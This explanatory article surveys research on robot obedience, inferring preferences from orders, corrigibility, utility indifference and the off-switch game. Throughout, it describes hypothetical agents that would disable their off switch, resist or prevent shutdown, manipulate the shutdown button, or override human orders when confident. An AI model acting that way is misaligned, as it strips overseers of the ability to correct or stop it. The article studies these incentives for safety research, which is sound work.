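# Should robots be obedient? Following orders, inferring preferences and the off-switch game

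## Orders as evidence of what a person wants

In AI research, the problem of robot obedience is whether a robot should carry out a person's orders as given or act on its own estimate of what the person wants. A "robot" here is any autonomous system that acts for someone, with or without a body. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley modeled the problem mathematically in two short papers. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked what a person loses if the robot always obeys.

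Milli and colleagues begin with a self-driving car. The car should yield if its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not if a child switches on manual driving by accident. In both cases someone on board has told the car to stop driving itself, so the two look much alike to its sensors. A blindly obedient car, which always carries out orders as given, would let the child drive, while a car that ignored everyone would keep speeding in the snow. The two orders differ in how much they reveal about what the people in the car want, which depends on who gave the order and on what the car already had reason to believe.

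Judges face the same choice when they read statutes. Brannon's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) explains that textualists keep mainly to the words of a rule such as "No vehicles in the park", while purposivists would ask whether keeping out an ambulance serves the rule's aim. Software that acts on intent is also old. Teitelman's *History of Interlisp* dates a feature called "Do What I Mean" (DWIM) to 1970. It corrected programmers' typing errors and carried on with the program.

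### A reward function that only the person knows

Both Berkeley papers assume the person has a reward function, or utility function, which assigns a number to each thing the robot could do, with higher numbers for what the person likes better. Only the person knows this function. In Milli and colleagues' version, the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features. For a car, the features might be speed and grip on the road. The car can measure both, but it lacks the weights, which determine how much speed its owner would give up for a given amount of grip.

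A robot that doesn't know the weights can still choose by expected utility. For each action, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds the results, and picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a robot puts the chance that its owner wants coffee at 70% and the chance of tea at 30%, with the right drink worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Coffee then has an expected value of 0.7 and tea 0.3, so the robot makes coffee. But if coffee would keep an owner who wanted tea awake all night, and that outcome has a value of −5, the expected value of coffee falls to 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. The robot should then make tea, even though its owner probably wants coffee.

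The off-switch paper openly assumes that people have a reward function, or utility function, which they follow at least roughly but cannot write down correctly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that a robot in such a model can be unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether the person has one. The objection is fair, and it is probably strongest for large questions of value. For a choice of drinks, or of speeds on a snowy road, the model needs little more than a rough scale for a few options.

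### How often the order is right

People misspeak and press wrong buttons. Both papers cover such errors with one rule, which describes a "noisily rational" person, someone who chooses better options more often than worse ones:

probability of an order ∝ exp(value of the ordered action / β)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.72) raised to the power x, β (beta) is the amount of noise in the person's choices, and ∝ means "proportional to". The probability of each order is its exp(value/β) divided by the sum of exp(value/β) over all possible orders.

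Suppose a person is choosing between tea and coffee, and the drink they prefer is worth 1 and the other 0. At β = 1 the drinks have weights of 2.72 and 1, so the person orders the one they prefer with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%. That probability is 88% at β = 0.5 and 62% at β = 2. It approaches 100% as β falls towards 0, and 50% as β grows.

Under this rule, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. At β = 1, widening the gap in value between the two drinks from 1 to 3 reduces the rate of wrong orders from 27% to 5%. But the rate depends only on the ratio of value to β, so a person with a gap of 2 and a β of 2 orders exactly like a person with a gap of 1 and a β of 1. A robot that sees only orders therefore can't distinguish strong preferences expressed carelessly from mild ones expressed with care.

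Real mistakes are more systematic than this. An owner who wrongly believes the road is dry will ask for too much speed every time. Milli and colleagues accept that people are not noisily rational, and cite other researchers' models of people with false beliefs or plans that change over time.

### What a robot can learn from one order

The rule predicts orders from preferences. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described it as roughly the opposite of planning, which starts from a reward function and looks for actions that score well.

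With a single order, the method comes down to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Say the robot starts at even odds between tea and coffee, and the person orders tea. At β = 1, someone who prefers tea orders it 73% of the time, and someone who prefers coffee orders tea by mistake 27% of the time. The probability that this person prefers tea is therefore

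(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

The order raises the robot's estimate from 50% to 73%, so the robot makes tea. A robot that starts from even odds will always obey, whatever the value of β, but it may disobey if it starts with some reason to expect a different order. The table gives the probability that the person prefers tea after one order for tea, from two starting estimates.

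| β | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 62% | 15% |
| 10 | 52% | 11% |

In the right-hand column, the robot makes coffee every time, despite the order. Only a person with β below about 0.455 would be reliable enough for one order to outweigh that starting belief.

The child in the car belongs in the bottom right corner. The car has good reason to believe that nobody on board wants a child to drive, and an accidental press is about as likely whatever the passengers want, so the press barely changes its estimate. The owner in the snow has a low β, and a car on a slippery road has less reason to be sure of its own plan. But somebody has to supply β and the starting belief, and a car that mistook its owner for the child would apply the same formula and keep speeding.

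Teitelman's DWIM handled this with a rule of thumb. When a programmer typed a word it didn't recognise, DWIM measured how closely the word matched each entry on a list of candidates. If the match was very close, as with a doubled letter, it corrected the word without asking and printed a message to say so. If the match was looser, it offered its best guess and waited for approval. If nobody was at the terminal, it eventually accepted or rejected the guess based on how close the match was.

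FOLDOC's *DWIM*, an online dictionary entry taken from the Jargon File, a hackers' glossary, includes a story about how this could go wrong. A user at the Xerox PARC laboratory typed `delete *$` to remove old backup files. There were none, so DWIM interpreted this as `delete *` and started to delete every file on the disk. The user stopped it after about half a dozen. The story may be exaggerated, but the weakness fits Teitelman's own description, in which closeness of spelling determined whether the program acted without the user's approval. The program did not factor in the harm a wrong guess could do, as an expected-utility calculation would have.

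### A game with one shared reward

So far, the person gives an order and the robot infers what the person wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two problems with this one-sided approach. The first is easy to fix. A robot that watches its owner head for the coffee every morning should learn to make coffee for the owner, but if it simply copied the reward function it inferred, it would get coffee for itself. The second problem is harder. Inverse reinforcement learning treats people as if they acted with no robot around, but someone who knows that a robot is learning from them may act differently in order to teach it.

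"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, determined by the person's preferences. The person knows these preferences from the start, while the robot has only a probability for each set of preferences the person might have. At every step, both players see the state of the world and act, and each sees what the other did. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or instruct the person to teach, because both receive more reward when the robot understands the person's preferences better.

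An example with office supplies shows the value of teaching the robot. The person values each paperclip at θ (theta) and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. First the person makes two items, in any mix. Then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A person who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this at face value would conclude that θ is above 0.5. If it had started with every value equally likely, its average estimate would now be 0.75, and it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the person. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the person values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.04 on the first step but gains 3.2 on the second.

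An action, and by extension an order, can be a deliberate signal as well as a sign of what the person likes best at that moment. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which studies robots that interpret actions as deliberate signals, cites a worry that these robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions, particularly about whether the person means to teach. Milli and colleagues keep the shared reward but model a simpler person, who gives orders by the noisily rational rule and doesn't shape them for the robot's benefit.

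Researchers now usually call such a game an assistance game. For years they could solve only toy versions, with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals and a plan that only the builder could see. In tests with a simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's own block placements and removals from about 200 to 158 and raised the share of the house completed from 71% to 80%. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the framework to assistants built on language models, with the user's possible intents written in ordinary language.

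### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Another line of work began with the off switch. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. Such a system at least tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

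Almost any goal gives a capable agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is off achieves nothing. Soares and colleagues tried to solve this through the agent's utility function. Say an agent expects a value of 10 from carrying on with its work. If shutting down on command scores 3, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down scores 15, it gains by provoking someone into pressing it. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had proposed a correction that makes shutting down score the same as carrying on, which here means adding 7 in the first case and subtracting 5 in the second. The agent then gains nothing by changing the odds that someone presses the button, and it still shuts down when someone does.

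Soares and colleagues found that this was not enough. An indifferent agent will not give up even a tiny amount of value to make sure that the machines it builds obey the button. It can also inflate its own expected value. Suppose a coin toss brings the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails, so that its expected value is 5. The correction makes the agent plan as though the button will not be pressed. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, it will plan as though the coin will land heads and calculate an expected value of 10.

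An assistance game gives the robot no special reward for shutdown. A press of the off switch is one more order, so it is evidence about what the person wants, and a robot that is unsure of the person's preferences can have a reason to leave the switch working. Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty about the utility function and doubted that it would be enough. They imagined an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers assume that they can complain if it does something alarming. The agent would look into whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and Soares and colleagues expected it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop the drugging, because it was uncertain about which drug works better but not about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

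## The off-switch game: why an unsure robot would wait

Unlike the drugging agent, the robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game is unsure how much its next action is worth to the person it serves. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, had pointed out that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. He was answering people who had argued that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone had programmed it to protect itself.

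### Three moves and a switch

The robot has one action in mind, worth U to the person. The person knows U, which may be positive or negative, and the robot has only a probability for each value. The robot moves first, and it can do one of three things:

- act at once, for instance by disabling its off switch first, which gives the person U;
- switch itself off, which gives the person 0;
- propose the action and wait, which gives the person U if the person allows the action and 0 if the person presses the switch.

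Since the robot's only aim is to do well by the person, it compares expected values. Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the robot thinks possible. Waiting is worth E[πU], where π is the probability that the person allows an action of value U. The incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two options:

Δ_wait = E[πU] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. By waiting, the robot therefore keeps every possible gain and avoids every possible loss. Acting at once would risk the losses, and switching off would give up the gains, so Δ_wait is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

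This depends on π rising with U. Suppose lightning, rather than a person, hits the switch 40% of the time, whatever the action is worth. Then π is always 0.6, and waiting is worth 0.6 × E[U]. If E[U] is 10, the robot gets 6 by waiting and 10 by acting. If E[U] is −10, it gets −6 by waiting and 0 by switching itself off. A robot never gains by waiting when its switch is pressed at random, because the press carries no information about whether the action is bad.

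### Booking a hotel

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) illustrates the result with a hotel booking, and Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) works through the figures. Rob, a robot assistant, is considering an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking it outright has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice likes the idea, and in those cases the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 comes from avoiding the bookings that Alice would veto, which have a probability of 40% and an average value of −20.

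Neth then makes Rob more confident. If the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, but gains only 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem about the value of information, which Neth credits to I. J. Good (1967). An agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to lose by looking at free information before it chooses. Alice's answer is information of this kind, because Rob learns from it whether U is positive.

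Neth objects that Good's theorem has conditions that a real machine may not meet. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to get more information, because evidence can mislead. An agent that works with ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers may also prefer not to get it. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth doesn't estimate how often any of this would stop a robot from asking. But the guarantee covers only one kind of decision-maker, and a designer might have good reasons to build another, since many people are themselves cautious about worst cases.

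### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an autonomous car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think a car that offered the toddler a prominent off switch would be acting irresponsibly. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler pressing it would reveal very little about whether the drive is going well.

The extreme case is a robot that is certain of U. If U is 10 and the person would allow the action 90% of the time, waiting is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. If U is −10 and the person would wrongly allow the action 10% of the time, waiting is worth −1 and switching off is worth 0. In general, Δ_wait is −(1 − π)U when U is positive and πU when U is negative. It is never positive, and it is zero only if the person always chooses correctly. A robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the person's answer, so any chance that the person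 will make a mistake is a reason not to wait.

For a robot that is unsure, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that its belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their second theorem is then

Δ_wait = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction)

A correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess, such as stopping an action that the robot expects to be good. If corrections came at random, each would lose |μ| of value on average, and the second term subtracts this expected loss. The first term is the gain from corrections not being random, where π′ is how much the probability of permission rises for each extra unit of U. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the person's decisions follow the value of the action. If people were on average more likely to stop better actions, the first term would be negative and waiting would never be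 worthwhile.

The formula follows from a property of the bell curve, E[πU] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. When μ is positive, the robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from E[πU] leaves σ²E[π′] − μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability that the person stops the robot.

The table shows this for an action with an expected value of 10 and a noisily rational person, who allows an action worth U with probability π = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). A person with a β of 5 wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and a person with a β of 50 does so about 45% of the time.

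| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Person's noise (β) | σ²E[π′] | μ Pr(correction) | Δ_wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 10.90 | 3.75 | 7.15 |
| 30 | 50 | 4.12 | 4.54 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.02 | 1.21 | −1.19 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.00 | 4.50 | −4.50 |

The toddler belongs in the bottom row, where nobody would want the car to wait. The row above it is more worrying because the person is a fairly reliable adult, yet the robot is so confident that it still acts without asking. That is dangerous if the robot's confidence is unjustified, and the formula gives the same answer whether it is or not.

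A robot may also underestimate people. Someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare may choose differently on different days. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a robot which assumes people can rank everything will mistake this for irrationality. In the off-switch game, such a robot would have less reason to wait for the person's decision.

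### The cost of making a robot less sure

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether a designer should make a robot more uncertain so that it defers more. Their robot is built for customers whose preferences vary. It gets a noisy indication of what each customer wants, and the designer can make it treat that indication as noisier than it is. Exaggerating the noise strengthened the robot's incentive to wait. But the robot was most valuable to customers when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and its value fell as the designer exaggerated the uncertainty further.

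The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a customer can veto a bad proposal but can't turn it into a good one. If an assistant has twenty hotels to pick from and disregards most of what Alice has told it, it will ask her permission to book the wrong one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident robot will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

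So the designer has to give the robot the right amount of uncertainty, which is harder than making it very unsure. It also means that safety and usefulness conflict when a robot has many options.

### Wrong answers and binding answers

Neth's main objection needs no unusual theory of decisions. Rob might mishear Alice, or Alice might lie, or say yes to a hotel out of self-deception. Let ε be the probability that the answer is the opposite of what Alice really prefers. For the hotel worth between −10 and 90, asking is now worth

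0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking outright is still worth 40, so Rob stops asking once ε passes about 1.2%. With the riskier hotel, worth between −40 and 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε and booking outright is worth 10, so Rob keeps asking until ε reaches about 31%. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers determine the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of error: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the person's reliability in each case.

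The 1.2% threshold is based on the assumption that Alice is as likely to turn down a wonderful hotel by mistake as a barely acceptable one, which is a little unfair to her. If her mistakes follow the noisily rational rule instead, she makes most of them when little is at stake, and Rob keeps asking until about 8% of her answers are wrong. But Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, there is still some level of confidence at which Rob stops asking.

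Neth explains that this is consistent with the principle that free information never hurts, because waiting in the off-switch game also binds the robot to the person's decision. Suppose that ε is 2%. Booking outright is worth 40, and waiting is worth slightly less, 39.7. Hearing Alice's answer and then deciding freely is also worth 40, because Rob would book either way. After a "no", Rob thinks it about 84% likely that Alice dislikes the hotel. But a hotel that Alice likes is worth 45 on average and one that Alice dislikes only −5, so booking still has an expected value of about 2.8.

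Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limit of their model, which assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, find out more about U, and then decide for itself.

One reply to Neth is that Rob is behaving sensibly. If Rob has good grounds for thinking Alice will like the hotel, and knows the line is bad, a "no" may well be noise. Neth accepts this where Rob's starting beliefs, or prior, are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to help designers who can't write down the right reward function, and Neth sees no reason to think the right prior would be easier to write down.

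The argument depends on what the robot's prior leaves out, because uncertainty protects people only from mistakes that the robot suspects it might be making. Neth borrows another example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. Suppose a robot gives the plan a 99% chance of being worth 40 and a 1% chance of being worth −1,000. Acting is worth 29.6 and waiting is worth 39.6 − 49.6ε, where ε is the chance that the human answers wrongly, so the robot would ask first even if one answer in six were wrong. A robot that had never considered that people might mind the colour of the sky would see no such risk and would go ahead.

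### When the robot knows what the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot can have reason to bypass a perfectly rational person.

In their File Deletion game, a person wants to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The robot has a piece of code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which suits version 1.0, or modern code, which suits version 2.0, and only the robot knows which. Running the code has these values, while not running it is worth 0:

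| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits, the person has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. The average payoff is −1 on version 1.0, so the person stops the robot, and 2 on version 2.0, so the person lets it go ahead. The expected value is 1. The two do better if the robot runs legacy code at once and waits only with modern code. Running legacy code loses at most 1, and when the robot waits, the person knows the code is modern and can stop it on version 1.0, which avoids the crash worth −5. This joint policy has an expected value of 7/4, the highest possible.

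Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the best robot wait less often. In one variant of the game, there are three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code, A and B. When the person can see only the first digit of the version, the best robot always waits, and the expected value is 1. When the person can see the whole number, the best robot runs type A without asking and waits only with type B, and the expected value rises to 4/3. The person can then avoid the one disastrous combination, type B on version 1.0, without giving up the other five, but only if waiting is a reliable sign of type B.

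In both games, the robot that asks less often also serves the person better, at least by the numbers in the tables. Garber and colleagues say that such numbers may leave out part of what people care about, and they don't settle how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. An easier solution to the File Deletion game is to let the robot say which type of code it has. The person could then make every decision correctly, for a value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a robot able to report everything it sees can always defer without loss. But when the set of messages is limited, allowing one more can make the best robot defer less.

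### The price of asking

All of these calculations leave out the burden on the person of answering questions. Freedman and Gleave (2022) point out this burden in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, describing a household robot that asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If each question lowers Alice's payoff by more than 0.5, Rob should book the safer hotel without asking, even if Alice's answers are always right.

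Freedman and Gleave also let the game run for many rounds. Suppose a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other 1. It proposes the bad action, and the person tells it to shut down. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to propose something better, so it pauses instead of shutting down. Giving the person a third answer, "wait", solves this problem, because a person who still orders a shutdown is signalling that nothing else the robot could offer is worth having. Even without that answer, the robot in this example doesn't carry out the action the person rejected. Freedman and Gleave find this somewhat reassuring, and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

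A different response is to reward deference directly instead of deriving it from uncertainty. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the robot a utility function with five weighted parts. Waiting for the person has the largest weight and the task the smallest, so no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that this robot waits whenever it can, whatever it and the person each know and however often the person makes mistakes, so it would also wait for the toddler.

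## What obedience costs, and when disobedience costs more

Milli and colleagues work out what a person loses when a robot defers unconditionally, as Nayebi's does. They swap the roles in the off-switch game, so the person proposes an action by ordering it and the robot decides whether to carry it out.

### Orders in independent rounds

At each step the person and the robot both see the state of the world, such as a car's speed and the snow on the road. The person orders an action, and the robot either takes that action or chooses another. Their shared reward depends on what the robot did, not on the order. Milli and colleagues call this a supervision POMDP. POMDP stands for partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made without seeing everything that matters.

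In the full model, a robot might take a poor action now to learn something useful for later. Milli and colleagues remove this complication by making the rounds independent, so the robot's actions don't affect the situation it faces next. The robot only has to pick the best action for the current round, using every order so far, including the latest.

The simplification also removes some of the danger, because no action in such a game can wreck the car or disable an off switch. Each act of disobedience can spoil only one round. The person's orders depend only on the current situation and on fixed preferences, so the person never insists or explains after the robot overrules them.

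Two quantities describe how the robot does. Its obedience rate is the probability that its action is the one ordered. Its autonomy advantage is the expected extra reward from its own choice:

Δ_auto = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action]

A blindly obedient robot has an obedience rate of 100% and a Δ_auto of 0. A robot can have a positive Δ_auto only if it sometimes disobeys.

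### Why the best robot sometimes disobeys

Milli and colleagues prove that the best robot acts on the posterior mean, the average of the weights it still considers possible after receiving its orders. If a car assigns equal probability to its owner giving grip a weight of 1 or 3, it acts as though the weight were 2. An average is enough because the reward is a weighted sum. This robot never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one, because it always compares the ordered action with its other options.

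The best robot is blindly obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. Every set of weights that fits a perfectly rational person's orders makes the latest order the best action, so the average of those sets does too. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that keeps learning will eventually recognise some of them. In the limit, any robot whose estimate settles on the true weights obeys only when the order is right, and its Δ_auto reaches the highest possible value.

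That highest value is greater for people who make more mistakes, because the robot has more to correct. But their orders are poorer evidence of what they want, so the robot takes longer to reach that value.

Extending the tea and coffee example over many rounds, which Milli and colleagues' paper does not do, shows the size of these effects. The person always prefers the same drink. With the same values as before and a β of 1, they order it 73.1% of the time, so blind obedience earns 0.731 a round. The inferring robot starts with even odds, then multiplies its odds on tea by 2.72 after each order for tea and divides them by 2.72 after each order for coffee. It therefore makes whichever drink the person has ordered more often. In a tie, it follows the latest order.

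| Round | Inferring robot earns | Δ_auto | Obedience rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.822 | 0.091 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.876 | 0.144 | 76% |
| 11 | 0.952 | 0.221 | 74% |
| Limit | 1 | 0.269 | 73% |

In round 3 the robot disobeys only if the first two orders agree and the third differs, which happens 20% of the time. Disobeying is right in 73% of those cases. In the other 27%, the first two orders were both mistakes, and the robot overrules the person's first correct order.

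### When the robot has nothing left to learn

After about 43 rounds, orders for the preferred drink outnumber orders for the other by 20 on average. If the preferred drink is tea, the robot's odds on tea are about 485 million to one. A new order for coffee lowers them to 178 million to one, so a single order no longer changes which drink the robot makes. If the person then permanently switched to preferring coffee, the robot would keep making tea for roughly another 43 rounds, because its model doesn't allow for a change of taste.

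In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Hadfield-Menell said that a robot that learns over time may start out with an incentive to accept human control, but that we should expect it to lose that incentive.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, regards this as a basic flaw in relying on uncertainty. His objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with an AI that is unsure whether people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. In the off-switch game, the AI would let them, because they know something it doesn't. But it would do better by its own estimate to prevent the shutdown, find out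 which of the three they want, and make that. If people want none of the three, the AI's uncertainty doesn't protect them.

Stuart Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if it had initially given the true goal zero probability. If its starting belief left out the true goal but included one only 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the available value. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. It can also foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He also expects any learning rule that people now know how to write down to settle on a goal far from human values.

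Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether an AI could end up with a model of human preferences that nobody can correct. In Milli and colleagues' theorems it can't, and the loss of deference does no harm because the robot ends up overruling only bad orders. Yudkowsky's objection applies when the model is wrong, which can happen even when the orders look normal.

### A reason the robot cannot see

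In the earlier example, a person orders tea 73% of the time and coffee 27% of the time. If that person instead never made a mistake, they would want coffee on 27% of days, perhaps because they slept badly, and the robot couldn't observe how they slept. It would receive the same orders as before and still conclude that it serves a tea drinker who often misspeaks.

Obeying now earns 1 in every round. Each time the robot disobeys, it serves the wrong drink, so its average reward equals its obedience rate. That average falls from 0.80 in round 3 to 0.76 in round 5 and 0.731 in the limit, where Δ_auto is −0.269. It falls because more evidence makes the robot more confident in its mistaken conclusion.

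Most real people would fall between these two cases. If some orders for coffee are slips and others are sincere, a robot that overrides them all does better than one that obeys only if more than half are slips. If the harm to the person of getting tea after a bad night is 3 instead of 1, more than three quarters would have to be slips. The robot cannot tell from the orders what share are slips.

### Too few features and too many

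Milli and colleagues tested wrong models in simulations. In each run, they gave a simulated person random weights and had that person choose among 10 actions with 10 features each, at β = 2. The robot's model had between 1 and 20 features. They also published a notebook that anyone can use to rerun the experiments.

Robots with missing features obeyed less often than they should have, and their Δ_auto could be negative, in which case blind obedience would have served the person better. Robots with surplus features obeyed more often than a robot with the right model, but they still outperformed blind obedience, and their Δ_auto approached the maximum.

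In the extreme case of a single feature, a robot might believe that people care only about speed. It can then imagine someone who wants the fastest of ten actions or someone who wants the slowest, but nobody who wants any of the eight in between, so it treats an order for any of those eight as a mistake. With surplus features, the robot can think of more reasons for an order and takes longer to decide that the order was wrong.

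Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few. That seems right, but it would help the coffee drinker only if one of the extra features tracked sleep. If the extra feature were the colour of the mug, the robot would eventually learn that the colour doesn't matter and go back to serving tea.

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell used these results to argue for off switches. People will probably never tell a robot about everything they care about, so a robot that works from a partial list should give more weight to what people tell it than would be best by its own calculations.

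### Giving the first order the benefit of the doubt

The best robot needs a starting belief and a value for β, and calculating the posterior mean can take a lot of computation in complex settings. A robot that needs less computation ignores any starting belief and uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that makes the person's orders most probable.

After one order, this robot obeys whenever some set of weights would make the order the best choice. Larger weights mean more is at stake, and noisily rational people rarely make serious mistakes, so scaling up those weights pushes the probability of the order towards 100%. The probability never reaches 100%, so Milli and colleagues cap the size of the weights. No other preference-inferring robot is more obedient to a first order.

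The robot still refuses some orders. A café might offer coffee with no milk or sugar, one measure of each, or two of each, and the robot values each option as a weighted sum of the milk and sugar in it. If the two weights add up to a positive number, two of each is best, and if they add up to a negative number, none is best. Because a weighted sum cannot represent a preference for moderate amounts, no weights make one of each the single best choice, so the robot will not serve it, even though plenty of people like their coffee that way.

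The maximum likelihood robot also acts the same whatever β it assumes. Orders depend only on the ratio of the weights to β, so a robot that assumes twice the true β estimates weights twice as large and ranks the actions in the same order. The best robot's actions can change with the β it assumes, because β determines how far orders can shift its starting belief. Suppose it starts with a 10% chance that the person prefers tea and hears two orders for tea. If it assumes a β of 1, it raises that chance to 45% and makes coffee, but if it assumes 0.5, it raises the chance to 86% and makes tea.

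Milli and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the simpler estimate. But that estimate ignores the starting belief, so a car using it would hand over the wheel based only on the child's first press of the button.

### A trial period of ten orders

The maximum likelihood robot should obey almost any first order, so a refusal suggests a problem with its model. Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys every order but also checks whether it would have obeyed that order if it had been the first. If it would have obeyed nearly all of them, it begins to act on its own estimate. Otherwise, it assumes that its model lacks features and keeps obeying permanently.

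The test suits the simulations well. With ten features and ten random actions, for any order there is a set of weights that justifies it, so a robot with the right model should pass on all ten orders. A robot with one feature would pass on only about a fifth of them. Robots that used the test earned more than the plain maximum likelihood robot when features were missing, and did as well when none were.

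The test would miss the coffee drinker. Each order fits a preference for the drink ordered, so the robot scores ten out of ten and starts to override orders. Checking the orders together wouldn't help, because a tea drinker with a β of 1 produces the same mixture.

### Tests with people

Later experiments examined people's physical corrections of a robot for signs that its model was wrong. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body. The robot's model has no feature for distance from people, but the push also moves the arm towards the table, so the robot wrongly learns to carry things lower.

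Their remedy is to compare each push with the easiest push that would have had the same effect. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pressed straight down. A mostly sideways push suggests that she wanted something else, so the robot changes its estimate little or not at all. Twelve people corrected an arm carrying a cup. When the robot's model lacked the feature they were correcting, this method brought its movements significantly closer to what they wanted than learning from every push did. When the model had the feature, there was no significant difference.

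Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, extended the idea to demonstrations, in which people guide the arm through the whole task. The robot estimates how noisy the person seems under every preference it can represent. If the person looks erratic under all of them, the model is probably missing something. But they warn that a robot may explain a demonstration fairly well with the wrong features and mistake the gap in its model for slight noise. This risk grows as the model becomes richer, so adding features, as Milli and colleagues advise, leads the robot to give people more benefit of the doubt but also makes it harder for the robot to detect that its model is wrong.

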